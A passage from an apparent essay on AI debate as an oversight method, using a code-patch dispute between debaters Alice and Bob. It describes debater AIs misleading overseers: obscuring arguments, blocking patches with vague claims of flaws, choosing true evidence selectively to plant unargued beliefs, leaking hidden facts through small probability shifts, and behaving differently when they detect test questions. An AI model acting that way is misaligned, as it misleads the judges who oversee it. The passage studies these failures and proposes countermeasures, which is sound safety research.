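The parties can discuss a disputed starting point separately. Bob might defend his rule about customer data by citing a promise in the company's contracts, which Alice accepts. They may also agree on how to test the disputed belief, for instance by measuring how many writes the patch loses. If they still can't resolve the dispute, a judge can settle it without persuading either of them.

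An overseer of AI systems is in a better position than Fogelin's disputants. The manager who can't read code may still know how much lost data the company will tolerate, and has the authority to decide. The debaters then have to establish what the choice would involve. A program can compute the grounded extension twice, first ranking Alice's argument about speed higher and then Bob's argument about lost data. If the verdict is the same both times, the disagreement about values doesn't matter. If it changes, the judge gets the conditional answer that the patch is acceptable only if the company accepts losing one write in ten million.

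Disagreements about standards of evidence are harder for the judge to settle. Alice might think a week of automated tests is enough to show that a patch is safe, while Bob wants three months of real use. The manager may have no basis for choosing, but the debaters can often turn part of the disagreement into a question of fact, such as how many of the earlier patches that passed a week of tests failed within three months. The manager can look that up, then decide what failure rate is acceptable.

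One sign of a deep disagreement is that neither debater would change its answer, whatever the proposed checks found. But a debater that expects to lose on the facts could also invent a principle that makes the facts irrelevant. If Bob says no risk of data loss is acceptable, but accepted a small one when he defended his own patch last week, the overseer can ask him why the rule is absolute now.

### When to return no verdict

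The procedure should be able to return "no checkable crux" instead of a verdict. This result doesn't mean that the arguments are equally good or that the main claim is false. It means that the judge has no check that would settle the question. The overseer should return it if other lines of argument have also failed to produce a usable check and any of these conditions holds:

- The smallest set of claims that would settle the dispute is larger than the judge can check, or includes a claim that the judge can't check reliably.
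- A debater gives a high probability that an argument contains a flaw, but can't say where the flaw is likely to be.
- No claim that the judge can check would change either debater's answer, even though many claims would change their probabilities slightly.
- The verdict depends on a value or standard of evidence that the judge hasn't chosen.

The result should include the reason no single claim was found, because the next step depends on it. A hidden flaw needs independent evidence, many small differences need a sample of checks and a probability, and a dispute about values needs a decision by someone with the authority to make it.

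The overseer also has to decide what happens to the debaters. If "no checkable crux" counted as a draw, a losing debater would have a reason to make its argument as obscure as possible. Prover-estimator debate avoids this by penalizing the side that proposes an unstable argument. Under this rule, the overseer wouldn't merge the patch until Alice found a better argument. But then Bob could block any patch by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere, and the overseer would reject many good ones.

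Scoring Bob's probabilities would discourage this. On questions with known answers, the overseer can check whether the arguments Bob gives a 90% chance of being flawed are flawed nine times in ten. If only half of them are, his doubts should carry less weight in disputes where nobody knows the answer. This safeguard would be weaker if Bob could tell which questions were tests.

### True claims, selectively chosen

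Even when the judge finds a crux and checks it correctly, the debater that supplied it may have had another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, where the bridge is in fact unsafe and one debater can prove it in several ways. This debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it chooses the evidence that also suggests neglect. The judge reaches the correct verdict about safety but also forms a view about who is to blame, which nobody argued for or checked.

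Holland and colleagues' mathematical result concerns a narrower case, the version of doubly-efficient debate in which a debater reports probabilities for the opponent to challenge. They let the debater raise every report slightly if some hidden fact is true and lower it slightly if the fact is false. If the shifts are small enough, they hardly affect the debater's chance of winning, but the transcript still reveals information about the hidden fact, and the amount grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift.

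When a single crux decides the answer (K = 1), the result covers shifts of up to 1/2,400. Ignoring constant factors, a debater would need about 2,400² steps (nearly six million) to reveal most of the hidden fact, so a short debate would leak very little this way. Choosing which true claims to present could influence a judge much faster, as in the bridge example, but Holland and colleagues don't measure that effect.

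One proposal is to let the opponent challenge a steady bias over many steps as well as a large error in one. This would catch small shifts that all go in the same direction, but it would give the verifier more work. It wouldn't stop a debater from choosing between two true arguments.

Narrowing a dispute to one claim may make the choice of claim more influential. Suppose a patch contains code from two suppliers, and each supplier's code has a fault that would make the patch unsafe on its own. Bob reports only the first supplier's fault. The judge confirms it and correctly rejects the patch, but may also conclude that the first supplier's code is worse. If Bob does this every time, the company might drop a supplier that is no worse than the other.

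The overseer could ask both debaters for every fault that would be enough to reject the patch, then choose at random which one the judge checks. Alice has little reason to volunteer a second fault in her own patch, so a third model might have to look for one. The overseer could also review Bob's choices across many disputes. If forty patches each had faults in both suppliers' code and Bob reported the first supplier's fault every time, the overseer should ask him why.
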